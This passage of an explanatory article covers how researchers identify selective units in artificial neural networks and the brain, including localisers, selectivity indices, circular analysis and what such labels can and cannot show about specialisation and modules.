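# Selective units in neural networks: how they are found, and what they show about specialisation and modules

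## What it means to call a unit selective, specialised or part of a module

Selectivity analysis is a way to study what happens inside an artificial neural network, a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numbers called weights. A researcher gives the network different kinds of input, such as photographs of faces and of houses, and records how strongly each unit, a small element of the network, responds. The researcher then labels each unit by the kind of input it responds to most strongly, such as "face unit" for one that responds most to faces. The method comes from neuroscience, as does an unsettled argument about how much researchers can conclude from such a label.

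### Units, layers and readouts

A unit is an element of a network that outputs a number, called its activation. In the simplest design, the unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Each layer of units takes the previous layer's activations as inputs, and a last stage, the readout, converts the final activations into an answer such as "cat". Training gradually changes the weights until most answers on the example data are right. Engineers don't assign a role to each unit, so researchers have to look for those roles after training.

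Much of the work on image recognition concerns convolutional networks. These networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where the picture matches the filter. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) report that filters usually come to match edges in the early layers, textures in later layers and whole categories of object in the last layers, while some units in the middle match features that no one can put into words. AlexNet, the 2012 network that showed the potential of this design, has eight layers and 60 million adjustable parameters.

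Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer updates all the lists, first by mixing in information from other tokens (attention) and then by running each list separately through a small network. The readout turns the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

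Researchers use "unit" to mean a single artificial neuron, a whole feature map with its activations averaged into one number, or one coordinate of a transformer layer's output. Switching off a feature map removes a filter's output at every point in the image, rather than the single number removed by switching off one neuron.

### From single neurons to the face area

Physiologists have labelled brain cells by their preferred stimulus since at least 1959, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges in a particular part of the visual field. In 1972, Charles Gross showed that some cells in the temporal cortex of macaques respond most strongly to hands or faces. These recordings require electrodes in the brain, which are used only in animals and surgical patients. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the local rise in blood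 flow where the brain is active, let researchers look for similar preferences in the brains of healthy people.

*How ‘One Little Pink Dot’ Marked the Spot* (Beverly, 2022) describes how Nancy Kanwisher lay in a scanner in 1995 looking at pictures while two colleagues, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun, ran the session. One small patch on the underside of her brain responded more to faces than to objects, and the result held each time they repeated the scan. In the study the three published in 1997, 12 of 15 participants had such a patch. It is now called the fusiform face area.

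The procedure became as influential as the finding. Kanwisher (2010), in *Functional specificity in the human brain*, describes how researchers use a short "localiser" scan, with a fixed contrast such as faces against objects, to find the region in each person, and then measure how that region responds to new stimuli. She adds that they must not also use the localiser data to measure how selective the region is, because the selection favours responses that were high by chance. A localiser for an artificial network works the same way, but it picks out units instead of patches of cortex.

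In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues argued that the brain instead codes a category by a pattern of strong and weak responses over a wide area. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and scrambled images, and split each person's data in half. They counted chairs as correctly identified, for example, if the pattern for chairs in one half was more like the pattern for chairs in the other half than the pattern for shoes. Identification was correct in 96% of these pairwise comparisons. When they excluded, for each pair of categories, every point in the scan that responded most to either of the two, accuracy was still 94%. Using only the small region that responded most to faces, they identified the category correctly 83% of the time, and did better than chance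 for everything except shoes.

Haxby and colleagues concluded that the face area is not dedicated to faces and belongs to a wider representation of all objects. Their measurements are still compatible with Kanwisher's. A region can respond twice as strongly to faces as to anything else, as Kanwisher reports of the face area, and also carry a little information about chairs. Whether any other part of the brain uses that information is a separate question, and Haxby and colleagues noted that their analysis left open how brain damage can cause people to lose face recognition in particular.

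### Four claims about one face unit

Suppose a network has learned two tasks: naming the person in a portrait and naming the object in a product photograph. One unit in a late layer activates strongly for portraits. Someone might claim that the unit responds more to faces than to other things, that the network uses this response, that the unit matters more for recognising faces than for other tasks, or that it belongs to a face module. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and papers easily conflate them.

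Recordings of activations are enough to support the claim that the unit responds more to faces, though the exact threshold and the index used to express it vary between studies. But "more" means more than to the other pictures in the test, so the claim depends on which pictures were used. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with fMRI data from three people. A face-selective region responded clearly more to nine face concepts than to nine object concepts. Across all 720 concepts in the dataset, however, the responses declined smoothly, with no step between faces and other things, and the ten concepts with the strongest responses included animals and body parts. To test the imaginary unit, the researcher therefore needs many new pictures, including difficult cases such as dogs, hands and round, skin-coloured objects.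 If the unit responds to those nearly as much as to faces, "face unit" is the wrong name for it.

A recording of a unit's response doesn't show whether the network uses it. If every weight leading out of the unit were zero, its response could distinguish faces from objects perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information about the world, whether that information is relevant to the task, whether later stages can readily exploit its format, and whether they do exploit it. The signal that leaves the eye, for instance, carries information about which object is in view, but in a form that needs much more processing before anything can act on it.

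Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a decoder, to read some property off a network's activations. If the decoder succeeds, the information is there in an accessible form, but as Baker and colleagues stress, this cannot establish that the system itself uses it. The same limit applies to the 96% result in Haxby's experiment. In 2023, Harding made actual use of the information a formal requirement for language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates her criterion as requiring that the system use the information in its activations to perform the task.

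To show use, somebody has to interfere. In the network, the researcher can change the unit's activation while a portrait is on the input and see whether the name that comes out changes too. A classic study of patients did both halves of the job. Allison, Ginter and colleagues, in *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, worked with 24 people who had electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex. Small regions gave a distinctive electrical response to faces and none to cars, butterflies or scrambled pictures. When the researchers passed current through the same places, patients were often unable, for a while, to name familiar faces. The recording alone would have left the role of those regions open; the stimulation ties them to the behaviour. (A negative result is harder to read, since other units may carry the same information and cover for the missing one.)

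Even so, a unit that the network uses for faces may be just as important for other tasks. If disabling it lowers accuracy by five points on both people and products, its preference for faces doesn't show that it matters more for them. The claim that it does is a claim of functional specialisation, which needs evidence from at least two tasks. Kanwisher distinguishes showing that a function engages one region more than other regions from showing that a region is engaged more by one function than by other functions. Only the second shows that the region is specialised, though many imaging studies blur the two. Similarly, finding that losing one unit hurts face recognition more than losing any other unit only ranks the units for that task. Showing that the unit is specialised for faces also requires measuring how much its loss hurts other tasks, such as recognising products.

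Kanwisher's best example of the right kind of evidence comes from a brain region that prefers pictures of bodies. When researchers disturbed it with magnetic pulses, people became worse at perceiving the form of bodies but not at perceiving faces or the shapes of objects. The clinical evidence for faces is less clear than its reputation suggests. Brain damage can cause prosopagnosia, a loss of the ability to recognise faces, but Ritchie and colleagues point out that a deficit confined to faces is the exception when researchers systematically test these patients on other things as well. Kanwisher also insists that specialisation comes in degrees, so the useful result is how much worse people become with faces and how much worse with everything else.

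### What a module is

A module is a part of a system that does a distinct job, can be damaged separately and has limited exchange with the rest. A single unit can hardly be a module, though it may be part of one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the concept prominent in 1983, when he listed nine marks of a modular mental system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025) discusses all nine, including speed, automatic operation and a characteristic pattern of breakdown. Several don't apply well to artificial networks. In an ordinary image network, every unit computes its activation for every input in the same number of steps, so neither speed nor automatic operation distinguishes one group of units from another.

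Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, keep four properties that researchers can test in a network.

Calling a set of units a module means partly that it carries out a sub-function, one part of a larger job. For face units, a researcher has to specify which part, because detecting a face and telling whose it is are different jobs, and "face unit" could refer to either. Baker and colleagues cite the hypothesis that the fusiform face area encodes, in easily decodable form, whether something is a face but not whose it is, while a region further forward does more of the identifying. To support a claim about a sub-function, a researcher has to work out what inputs the units receive, what they output and how later layers use that output.

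Domain specificity is the requirement that the module respond to, and operate on, only certain kinds of input. Recordings bear on this directly, but a stronger response to one kind of input does not show that the module responds only to that kind. The face area has been the test case for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work from 2000 in which cars and birds also engaged it, as part of a wider argument that most sizeable regions of cortex take part in many tasks. Kanwisher replies that in scans of high enough resolution, no object other than a face has produced more than half the response that faces do. A response half as large as the response to faces would still not meet a strict reading of "only".

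Separate modifiability means that damage to one module leaves the others working. Lesion experiments test this by disabling the units for one task, such as naming faces, and checking whether the network can still do another, such as naming objects. If the two tasks rely on separate modules, each should survive the loss of the other's units. This is a stronger requirement than specialisation, since a set of units can matter more for faces and still matter a good deal for objects.

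The last property, information encapsulation, is the one Fodor regarded as more or less essential. An encapsulated system uses only its inputs and its own stored information. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently turned arrowheads look unequal even after you have measured them. Your knowledge of their lengths does not affect the part of vision that compares them. Lesions alone cannot establish encapsulation. In the imaginary network, a researcher could test for it by holding the portrait fixed, altering the activations of the object units by hand and seeing whether the face units' activations change. There is little reason to expect encapsulation by default, because in many designs each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it, so training would have to isolate the units by driving the unwanted weights towards zero.

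All four properties concern what the parts of a network do. Modularity in this functional sense is different from structural modularity, which concerns the wiring: a network is structurally modular to the extent that its connections fall into clusters, dense inside and sparse between. The usual measure, Q, is the share of connections that lie inside clusters minus the share one would expect if the wiring were random. For two equal groups of units, with every connection inside each group present and a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them, Béna and Goodman give

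Q = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*).

Q is 0.5 when there are no connections between the groups and 0 when all of them are present. It can be calculated without running the network, and it does not show whether one group handles faces and the other objects. In their small networks, Béna and Goodman found that even a fairly high Q did not guarantee such a division of labour.

Authors also differ in how many of these properties they require before calling something modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the requirements have steadily loosened since Fodor. Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind consists of modules, gives up encapsulation in Fodor's sense and eventually domain specificity too. He keeps little more than the idea of a part that can fail separately and whose inner workings are hidden from the rest. Barrett and Kurzban go further and count any functionally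 specialised mechanism as a module. Evidence that a set of units matters specially for faces would therefore support a face module in their sense, but would leave untested the property most important to Fodor's definition. The 1997 paper on the face area used "module" in its title on the evidence that a patch of cortex responded more to faces.

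## How selectivity is measured

Two research groups can study the same network and disagree about which of its units are face units, because each group chooses its own pictures, method of turning activations into a score, and cut-off. The order of the steps varies less, because most researchers have adapted it from the localiser scans that Kanwisher uses on people.

### A face localiser, step by step

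*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) tests whether units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words appear in a network trained without category labels. The researchers ran a localiser on a version of AlexNet trained to produce matching outputs for two distorted copies of the same photograph.

The first step is to choose the pictures. Prince and colleagues used a greyscale set from brain-scan research, with 288 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled images. The controls need to be chosen as carefully as the faces. If the faces were all colour close-ups and the other pictures were grey and distant, the localiser would pick out units that respond to colour or to large shapes. Using only greyscale pictures removes the colour difference. Scrambled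 images help to exclude units that respond to brightness and contrast in general, and bodies are among the harder pictures to distinguish from faces.

Next, the researcher feeds every picture to the network, with the weights fixed, and stores the activations. The researcher must also decide what counts as a unit. Prince and colleagues treated every position in a feature map as a separate unit, whereas Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, averaged each feature map into one number. A single position in an early layer takes input from only a small part of the picture, so it may not respond to a face elsewhere. An average over the map covers the whole picture, but a strong response at a few positions may raise it only slightly if most of the others are zero.

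The researcher then gives each unit a score. Prince and colleagues used a t-test, explained below, to compare each unit's activations for faces with its activations for each of the five other kinds of picture. They called a unit face-selective only if it passed all five comparisons. Comparing faces with the average of the other five kinds would have been a weaker test, because a unit that responds equally to faces and bodies can still respond more to faces than to that average.

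Researchers set the cut-off in several ways. Prince and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate at 5%, so on average no more than about one in twenty of the units that pass each comparison should do so by chance. They also tried keeping units whose mean response to faces was at least twice their mean response to every other category. This rule was stricter than the t-test in some layers and more lenient in others, though the two groups of units had similar average responses to new pictures. Other researchers rank the units and keep a fixed share, such as the top 1%. This is often done when looking for language units by contrasting sentences with strings of non-words. A fixed share makes it easy to compare groups of equal size across networks, but it always selects some units, even in a network with no face-selective ones.

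The final step is to confirm the result on independent images. Prince and colleagues used 400 colour pictures, 80 per category, with a wider range of objects than the cars and guitars in the first set. The units from the trained network still responded strongly to the category they had been chosen for.

The same check showed that the selectivity of units in an untrained network, with random weights, did not carry over to the second set of pictures. In one late layer, 14.6% of these units had passed the localiser for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% in the trained network. Chance alone would not produce so many after the correction for false discoveries. The untrained units did respond differently to the categories in the first set, probably because of simple differences in texture or layout. Holding back half of the original pictures might not have revealed that their selectivity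 failed to carry over, because both halves would have shared those differences.

### Selecting and testing on the same images

Kanwisher's warning about reusing localiser data also applies to networks, even with a perfectly designed set of pictures. In a brain scan, some of the chance variation is measurement noise. A trained network normally gives exactly the same activation each time it receives the same picture, so repeating the localiser with the same pictures adds no information. The chance variation comes from which pictures were included in the set.

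If 10,000 units have no preference for faces, some will still average higher on the faces in a localiser with 20 faces and 20 other pictures, because each unit's activation varies from picture to picture. A researcher who keeps the top 1% will have 100 supposed face units. On the same 40 pictures, these units' responses to faces will exceed their responses to the other pictures by about 0.9 standard deviations on average, if the activations follow a bell curve. On 40 new pictures, the average difference will be close to zero.

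Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how badly it can mislead to use the same data for selection and testing. They had brain scans of people looking at objects from several categories while performing one of two judgement tasks. They used all the data to select the points in the scan that responded differently between any two conditions, then split the data into halves, one to train a decoder and one to test it. The decoder identified both the category and the task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They got equivalent results when they put random numbers through the same procedure.

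Choosing the points without using the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category dropped to about 75%. The original task finding was therefore an artefact, and the category finding was exaggerated. Splitting the data after selecting the points had not prevented these errors, because the test half had already influenced the selection.

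The error can also occur when the selection and the test use different comparisons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected points by comparing A with D, then compared A with B in the same data. The region appeared significantly more active in A than in B in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a sound test would have given a false positive in about five. A network researcher would make the same mistake by selecting units that respond more to faces than to scrambled images, then using the same pictures to report that those units respond more to faces than to bodies.

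Dividing units into groups carries a similar risk. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes researchers who sort neurons by their activity before a treatment and find afterwards that the weak responders have become stronger. Some of those neurons were in the weak group only because their activity happened to be low at the first measurement, so it would probably have risen without the treatment.

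Kriegeskorte and colleagues found that 57 of the 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one analysis of this circular kind. They didn't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the faulty analysis and the distortion may be small. There is little excuse for taking the risk with an artificial network, because new pictures are very easy to obtain.

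### Ratios, distances and significance tests

Ari Morcos and colleagues borrowed the class selectivity index from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). For each unit, the researcher finds the class with the highest mean activation, m_max, and the mean activation for all the other classes, m_rest. The index is

SI = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest).

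If activations cannot be negative, SI runs from 0, when every class produces the same mean response, to 1, when only one class produces any response. SI is another way to express the ratio of the top class's mean response to that of the other classes. Martin (2021) explains in *Selectivity in Neural Networks* that an SI of 0.33 means the top class produces twice the mean response of the rest, and 0.5 means three times. The formula is smooth enough that Leavitt and Morcos used it as a penalty in training.

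Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that SI is low for a unit with a little information about every class. When there are many classes, SI can also be high for a unit that doesn't single out one class. Suppose a unit responds at strength 1 to two classes out of 1,000 and never to the others. The mean for "the rest" is then 1/999, and SI is 0.998, although the unit cannot distinguish its two classes. Comparing the top class with each of the others separately, as Prince and colleagues did, would rule this unit out.

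The face selectivity index (FSI) is usually the same fraction with the category fixed in advance:

FSI = (m_face − m_rest) / (m_face + m_rest).

This index runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for units that respond less to faces than to other things. Researchers often set the cut-off at about 0.3 or 0.33, close to the two-to-one ratio. Neither index works when activations can be negative, as they can be in a transformer's vectors. For example, a unit with a mean of 1 for faces and −0.9 for the rest would have an index of 19, which is meaningless on a scale that ends at 1. Prince and colleagues applied their two-to-one rule only to layers that replace negative sums with zero.

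A ratio of means takes no account of how much the responses vary from picture to picture. The measure called d-prime (d′) does, by dividing the difference between the means by a typical standard deviation, *s*:

d′ = (m_face − m_rest) / √((s_face² + s_rest²) / 2).

A unit's d′ for faces is 0 when its mean responses to faces and to other pictures are equal, and negative when its response to faces is weaker on average. It has no upper limit. If responses follow a bell curve, a d′ of 0.5 means that a random face produces a higher activation than a random other picture about 64% of the time, rising to 76% at a d′ of 1.

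The t-value compares the same difference with the uncertainty in the two means, which shrinks as the number of pictures, *n*, grows:

t = (m_face − m_rest) / √(s_face² / n_face + s_rest² / n_rest).

With *n* pictures in each group, t equals d′ times √(n/2). Like d′, it can be positive or negative and has no limit. Researchers convert t into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the unit had no real preference. In moderately large samples, a t of about 2 corresponds to the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, before any correction for testing thousands of units at once.

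Two imaginary units show how far these measures can disagree. Both have a standard deviation of 1 for faces and for other pictures.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation for faces | 1.0 | 10 |
| Mean activation for the rest | 0.5 | 9 |
| Face selectivity index (cut-off 0.3) | 0.33, passes | 0.05, fails |
| d′ (cut-off 0.65) | 0.5, fails | 1.0, passes |
| t with 100 pictures per group | 3.5 | 7.1 |
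| t with 20 pictures per group | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Unit 1's average activation doubles for faces, but its activations vary so much that a single one doesn't reliably indicate whether the picture shows a face. Unit 2's average activation hardly changes in proportion, but it separates the two kinds of picture better, so it is more useful to a later layer. Units usually add a constant to their weighted sums, so the next layer can easily cancel Unit 2's steady activation of 9 and keep only the difference. Subtracting 8.5 from every activation of Unit 2 would raise its index from 0.05 to 0.5 and leave its d′ at 1. The ratio makes more sense in brain scans, where it compares responses measured from a meaningful baseline.

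Whether Unit 1 passes the t-test also depends on the number of pictures. Its t-value rises from 1.6 with 20 pictures to 3.5 with 100, even though the unit itself is unchanged. Prince and colleagues used 288 pictures per category, which makes t 12 times d′, so even a unit with a d′ of 0.17 would reach a t-value of 2. A t-test therefore shows how confident a researcher can be that a difference exists, and with enough pictures even a trivial difference will be significant. The face units that Prince and colleagues found were well beyond trivial, with an average t-value of 9.3, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.8.

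### Hits and false alarms

Means and standard deviations summarise a unit's responses over many pictures, but the word "detector" implies that the unit should respond to each picture that contains a face and to no others. To check this, a researcher picks a threshold, defines the unit as "firing" when its activation exceeds that threshold, and counts how often it fires on pictures with and without faces.

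The hit rate, also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of faces that make the unit fire. The false-alarm rate is the share of other pictures that make it fire. Precision is the share of all firings that are to faces:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms).

All three run from 0 to 1. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and "maximum informedness" is its highest value across all thresholds.

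Precision, the share of a unit's firings that are to faces, depends on how common faces are. Suppose a unit fires at strength 1 for 90% of faces and 5% of other pictures, and otherwise stays at zero. Its face selectivity index is (0.90 − 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 0.89, its d′ is above 3 and its informedness is 0.85. If half the pictures are faces, 95% of its firings are to faces. If only one picture in 1,000 is a face, the same unit fires for 90 of the 100 faces in a set of 100,000 pictures and for 4,995 of the 99,900 others, so under 2% of its firings are to faces.

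Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a convolutional network to classify scenes and reported that units inside it had become detectors for objects, such as lamps, that no one had taught the network to recognise. For each unit, they collected the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly and asked people what those pictures had in common. They counted the unit as a detector if more than 75% of the pictures showed the same thing.

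In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded how about 5,200 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers responded to all 721,536 pictures that the network had classified correctly. They scored each unit on several measures of selectivity. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they sampled had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on the 60 pictures that activated them most. No unit responded more strongly to every member of one class than to every other picture. The closest was a unit that responded more strongly to 8% of the Monarch butterfly pictures than to any picture from another class.

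Another butterfly unit had an index of 0.92. Of its 60 strongest pictures, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so it was a detector by the criterion of Zhou and colleagues. But the set contained 1,241 pictures of Monarch butterflies. The other 1,182 fell below the threshold, and 72 of them produced no activation at all. Lowering the threshold to the point of maximum informedness, 0.82, included far more butterflies, but over 99% of the pictures above the new threshold showed something else.

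Gale and colleagues call that 99% a false-alarm rate. In the terms used here it is one minus precision, so it depends heavily on how rare the butterflies are. The unit with the highest maximum informedness in the study, also a butterfly unit, scored 0.91, which means that at most 9% of the other pictures made it fire. But 9% of 720,000 is about 65,000 pictures, compared with at most 1,241 butterflies. (These figures put the share of wrong firings at about 98%, slightly below the 99% that the paper also reports for this unit.) Even if the unit fired for every butterfly, it would have to fire for fewer than about one in 600 of the other pictures for most of its firings to be correct.

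The objection to the word "detector" is sound, since nobody could use either unit alone to find butterflies. The units may still be useful to the network, which combines thousands of weak signals before it gives an answer. Gale and colleagues accept that the unit they examined responds to some feature that is more common in Monarch butterflies than in other classes. They consider it a question of terminology how selective a unit must be to be called a "detector".

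The same pattern appeared in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, for units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. This method compares the area where a unit's feature map is active with the area that people have marked as showing an object, and accepts the label if the overlap is more than 4% of the two areas combined. On average, pictures of buses activated the units more than other pictures did, but none of the three units met the 75% criterion, and one had a precision of zero.

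Labels from generated images were no more reliable. To get these labels, a second program creates images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, and people say what they see. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers such images for more than 2,000 hidden units in two layers of AlexNet. Fewer than 5% of the units produced images in which at least 80% of the volunteers saw an object. Even for those units, the object matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph only about a quarter to a third of the time.

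### How far the measures agree

Martin, who also worked on the AlexNet study, wanted a measure that covered the whole range from unselective to perfectly selective units. He trained small networks to recognise irises, handwritten digits or clothing, and applied four measures to 9,547 units from the 78 networks that learned their task. None of the measures covered the full range, and the problem was worst for units that are nearly always silent. One unit activated for only one picture in the test set, a handwritten 1. Its class selectivity index and precision were both 1.0, because no other class activated it, but its maximum informedness was 0.0009, because it did not activate for any other picture of a 1. In the study, 11% of the units were silent for 99% of the pictures.

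The measures sometimes disagreed about which class a unit was selective for. One unit in a clothing network had its highest selectivity index for one class, its highest precision for a second and its highest informedness for a third, so a researcher who reported only one score would have given the unit a label that depended on the measure they chose. The choice of measure also affected general conclusions. Smaller networks had more selective units than larger ones by maximum informedness, but the selectivity index and precision showed no effect of size.

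Cut-offs also vary, even for the same measure. Martin points out that Jeffrey Bowers, who co-wrote the AlexNet study, had used the same measure in three earlier papers with cut-offs of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. It is the gap between a unit's lowest activation for any picture in a class and its highest activation for any picture outside it. In Martin's digit networks, 40% of the units passed a version of the 75% precision criterion, but none reached a gap of 0.5. The scores showed no natural break at either cut-off, so he treats selectivity as a matter of degree.

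Researchers usually use all these scores to find units that respond more to a category, but a unit can also signal a category by responding less. When Martin counted such "off" responses too, 80% of the units had their strongest class selectivity index for a class that lowered their activation, compared with 35% when using maximum informedness. The index exaggerates these responses because any class that never activates the unit scores −1, the most extreme value possible. A standard face localiser leaves out units that respond less to faces, whether or not the network uses them.

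Martin recommends maximum informedness, mainly because it does not inflate the scores of silent units. But it cannot rank the most selective units, because any unit that completely separates one class from the rest scores 1, no matter how narrow the gap.

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared measures of face selectivity to see which best predicted the effect of lesions. They used a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects, in which earlier lesion experiments had identified filters that mattered specifically for faces. They showed it the same kind of localiser pictures that Prince and colleagues used and applied four criteria: an FSI above 0.3, a d′ above 0.65, a t-test of faces against each other category, and a Wilcoxon test. The Wilcoxon test ranks all the activations and checks whether those for faces rank higher than the rest, so a few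 extreme values have little influence.

A unit here is a single position in a feature map, and a kernel is a whole filter. The FSI labelled up to 20% of units as face-selective, depending on the layer, while the other three criteria never labelled more than 3%. For kernels, d′ labelled the most, up to 35%. Summarising each feature map by its average gave fewer face-selective kernels than using its maximum.

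The two imaginary units suggest why the order changed. A single position is silent for most pictures and occasionally very active, so it has a low mean and a large spread, like Unit 1, which favours a ratio. Summarising a whole feature map tends to produce a higher number with less relative spread, as in Unit 2, which favours d′. Lado and Dobs do not test this explanation, but it fits their figures.

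For the lesion comparison, Lado and Dobs ranked the kernels in the last convolutional layer by how much disabling each one affected face recognition, then correlated those ranks with the selectivity scores. The FSI matched the lesion ranks most closely, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation is probably negative because rank 1 belongs to the kernel whose loss does the most damage, so a high selectivity score goes with a low rank number. They do not explain the sign, but they treat the result as agreement. The agreement is weak, since a correlation of −0.29 means that selectivity accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the lesion ranks. The other three measures ranked the kernels similarly to one another, but differently from both the FSI and the lesions.

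Lado and Dobs also tested whether the choice of measure affected how much the selected kernels revealed about a face's identity. They selected 96 kernels with each of four measures and trained a decoder on each set's activations to tell 100 people apart, using ten pictures of each person. Accuracy was very similar for all four sets. They conclude that the measures capture comparable task-relevant information, even though they rank the kernels differently. Another possibility is that identity information is so widespread in that layer that almost any 96 kernels would have done as well. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know how well a decoder performs with 96 random kernels.

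## What recordings find, and what they cannot show

Researchers who record from trained image networks find selective units in most layers, and some have tried to label whole layers at once. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced the method behind the bus detectors that Gale and colleagues later questioned. The researchers combined several collections of pictures in which people had labelled many visual concepts, and scored each layer by how many different concepts its units matched. Ten units that match buses therefore add only one to the count, and a concept that the network represents with a combination of units adds nothing. Earlier work had led them to expect such combinations, but they tested single units to find out how far a network separates concepts.

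A count of this kind needs a comparison. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the units in a layer with an equal number of random weighted sums of those units. The sums carry the same information, because the original activations can be calculated from them, but the units matched human concepts better. Labelling single units in these networks is therefore sensible as well as convenient.

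Even a good match only describes how a unit responds. Several later findings have made it harder to infer a unit's function from its responses, starting with the discovery of selective units in untrained networks.

### Selective units before training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, asked whether a brain could have face-selective cells before seeing any faces. They built 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights and showed them greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures, at a threshold of 0.001, compared with about 22 expected by chance. The units' average face selectivity index was similar to that of 158 neurons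 recorded in monkey temporal cortex. The units also responded less to scrambled and upside-down faces than to normal ones.

The researchers also found units selective for objects other than faces. In the set of units they examined most closely, 465 were selective for faces and 772 for horns. They tested 1,000 classes of object and found selective units for 39. These tended to be classes whose members share a simple layout, such as a daisy-like flower called gazania. Pictures with the same layout produce similar activations even when the weights are random, and a few units happen to have weights that suit that layout.

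An untrained network has no task, so the label "face unit" does not describe a function that these units perform. Baek and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish faces from other pictures using the 465 face units, and it performed almost as well as one that used the whole layer. This shows that the units carried the necessary information, but the researchers added the classifier that used it.

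In Prince and colleagues' own untrained AlexNet, selectivity in one late layer was weaker than after training, with an average t-value of 6.6 compared with 13.4, and it did not carry over to a second set of pictures. Baek and colleagues' units, by contrast, still responded more to faces in four new sets of face pictures, some of them in colour. The two groups studied different layers, and Prince and colleagues' second test was harder. It changed the objects as well as the faces, whereas Baek and colleagues describe only new faces. A unit that responds to a pale oval on a plain background could pass Baek and colleagues' test but fail Prince and colleagues' test.

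More recent evidence favours Prince and colleagues. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, ran a standard human localiser on 35 models and found robust selective units in all the trained ones and none of the untrained ones. Training also changed the units that Baek and colleagues had found. Average selectivity rose when the researchers added a set of faces to the training pictures, and fell when they removed recognisable faces. So to credit training with a network's face units, a researcher has to run the same localiser on an untrained copy, and then test both sets of units on new pictures.

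How many units count as selective can depend heavily on the details of the test. Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of the units in the last convolutional layer of an object-recognition network were selective for the number of items in a picture. They used 336 pictures of 1 to 30 items, in three styles that varied the items' size, spacing and shape. A unit qualified if its response differed significantly between numbers but showed no significant effect of style, either alone or in combination with number. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same test to a network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units qualified. When they tested the trained network with 20 pictures for each combination of number and style, instead of seven, the share fell to about 2%. With 80, it fell to zero.

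Zhang and Wu conclude that the number units resulted from using too few pictures. That seems right, but chance alone can't explain why 9.6% of units passed. At a threshold of 0.01, about 1% of units with no preference at all should pass, however many pictures are used. The more likely explanation is the requirement that style have no significant effect. A test with seven pictures per combination can easily miss a real effect of dot size, whereas a test with 80 detects it and the unit no longer qualifies. Many of the original units probably responded to number, but also to the size or spacing of the dots.

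*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that number units in an untrained network tended to respond most to the smallest or largest quantities, which suggests that their activation rose or fell as the picture filled up. After the network was trained on objects, more units responded most to quantities in between.

When Zhang and Wu trained a network to report the number of items in a picture, 68.4% of its units qualified as selective for number, and about 60% still did under the stricter test, with 100 pictures per combination. But the units were selective for number only within the range of pictures the network had learned from. Its accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 64.2% when the items varied 50% more in size than they had in training.

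### Labels that change with the test material

A label can fail in a trained network too, and someone who uses only one set of test material may not notice. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a transformer released in 2018. Their units were the 768 numbers that its last layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence. For each unit, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

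Any one of three text collections would have supported a confident label for unit 221, but the three labels would have been unrelated. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as a battle or a planned football stadium. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

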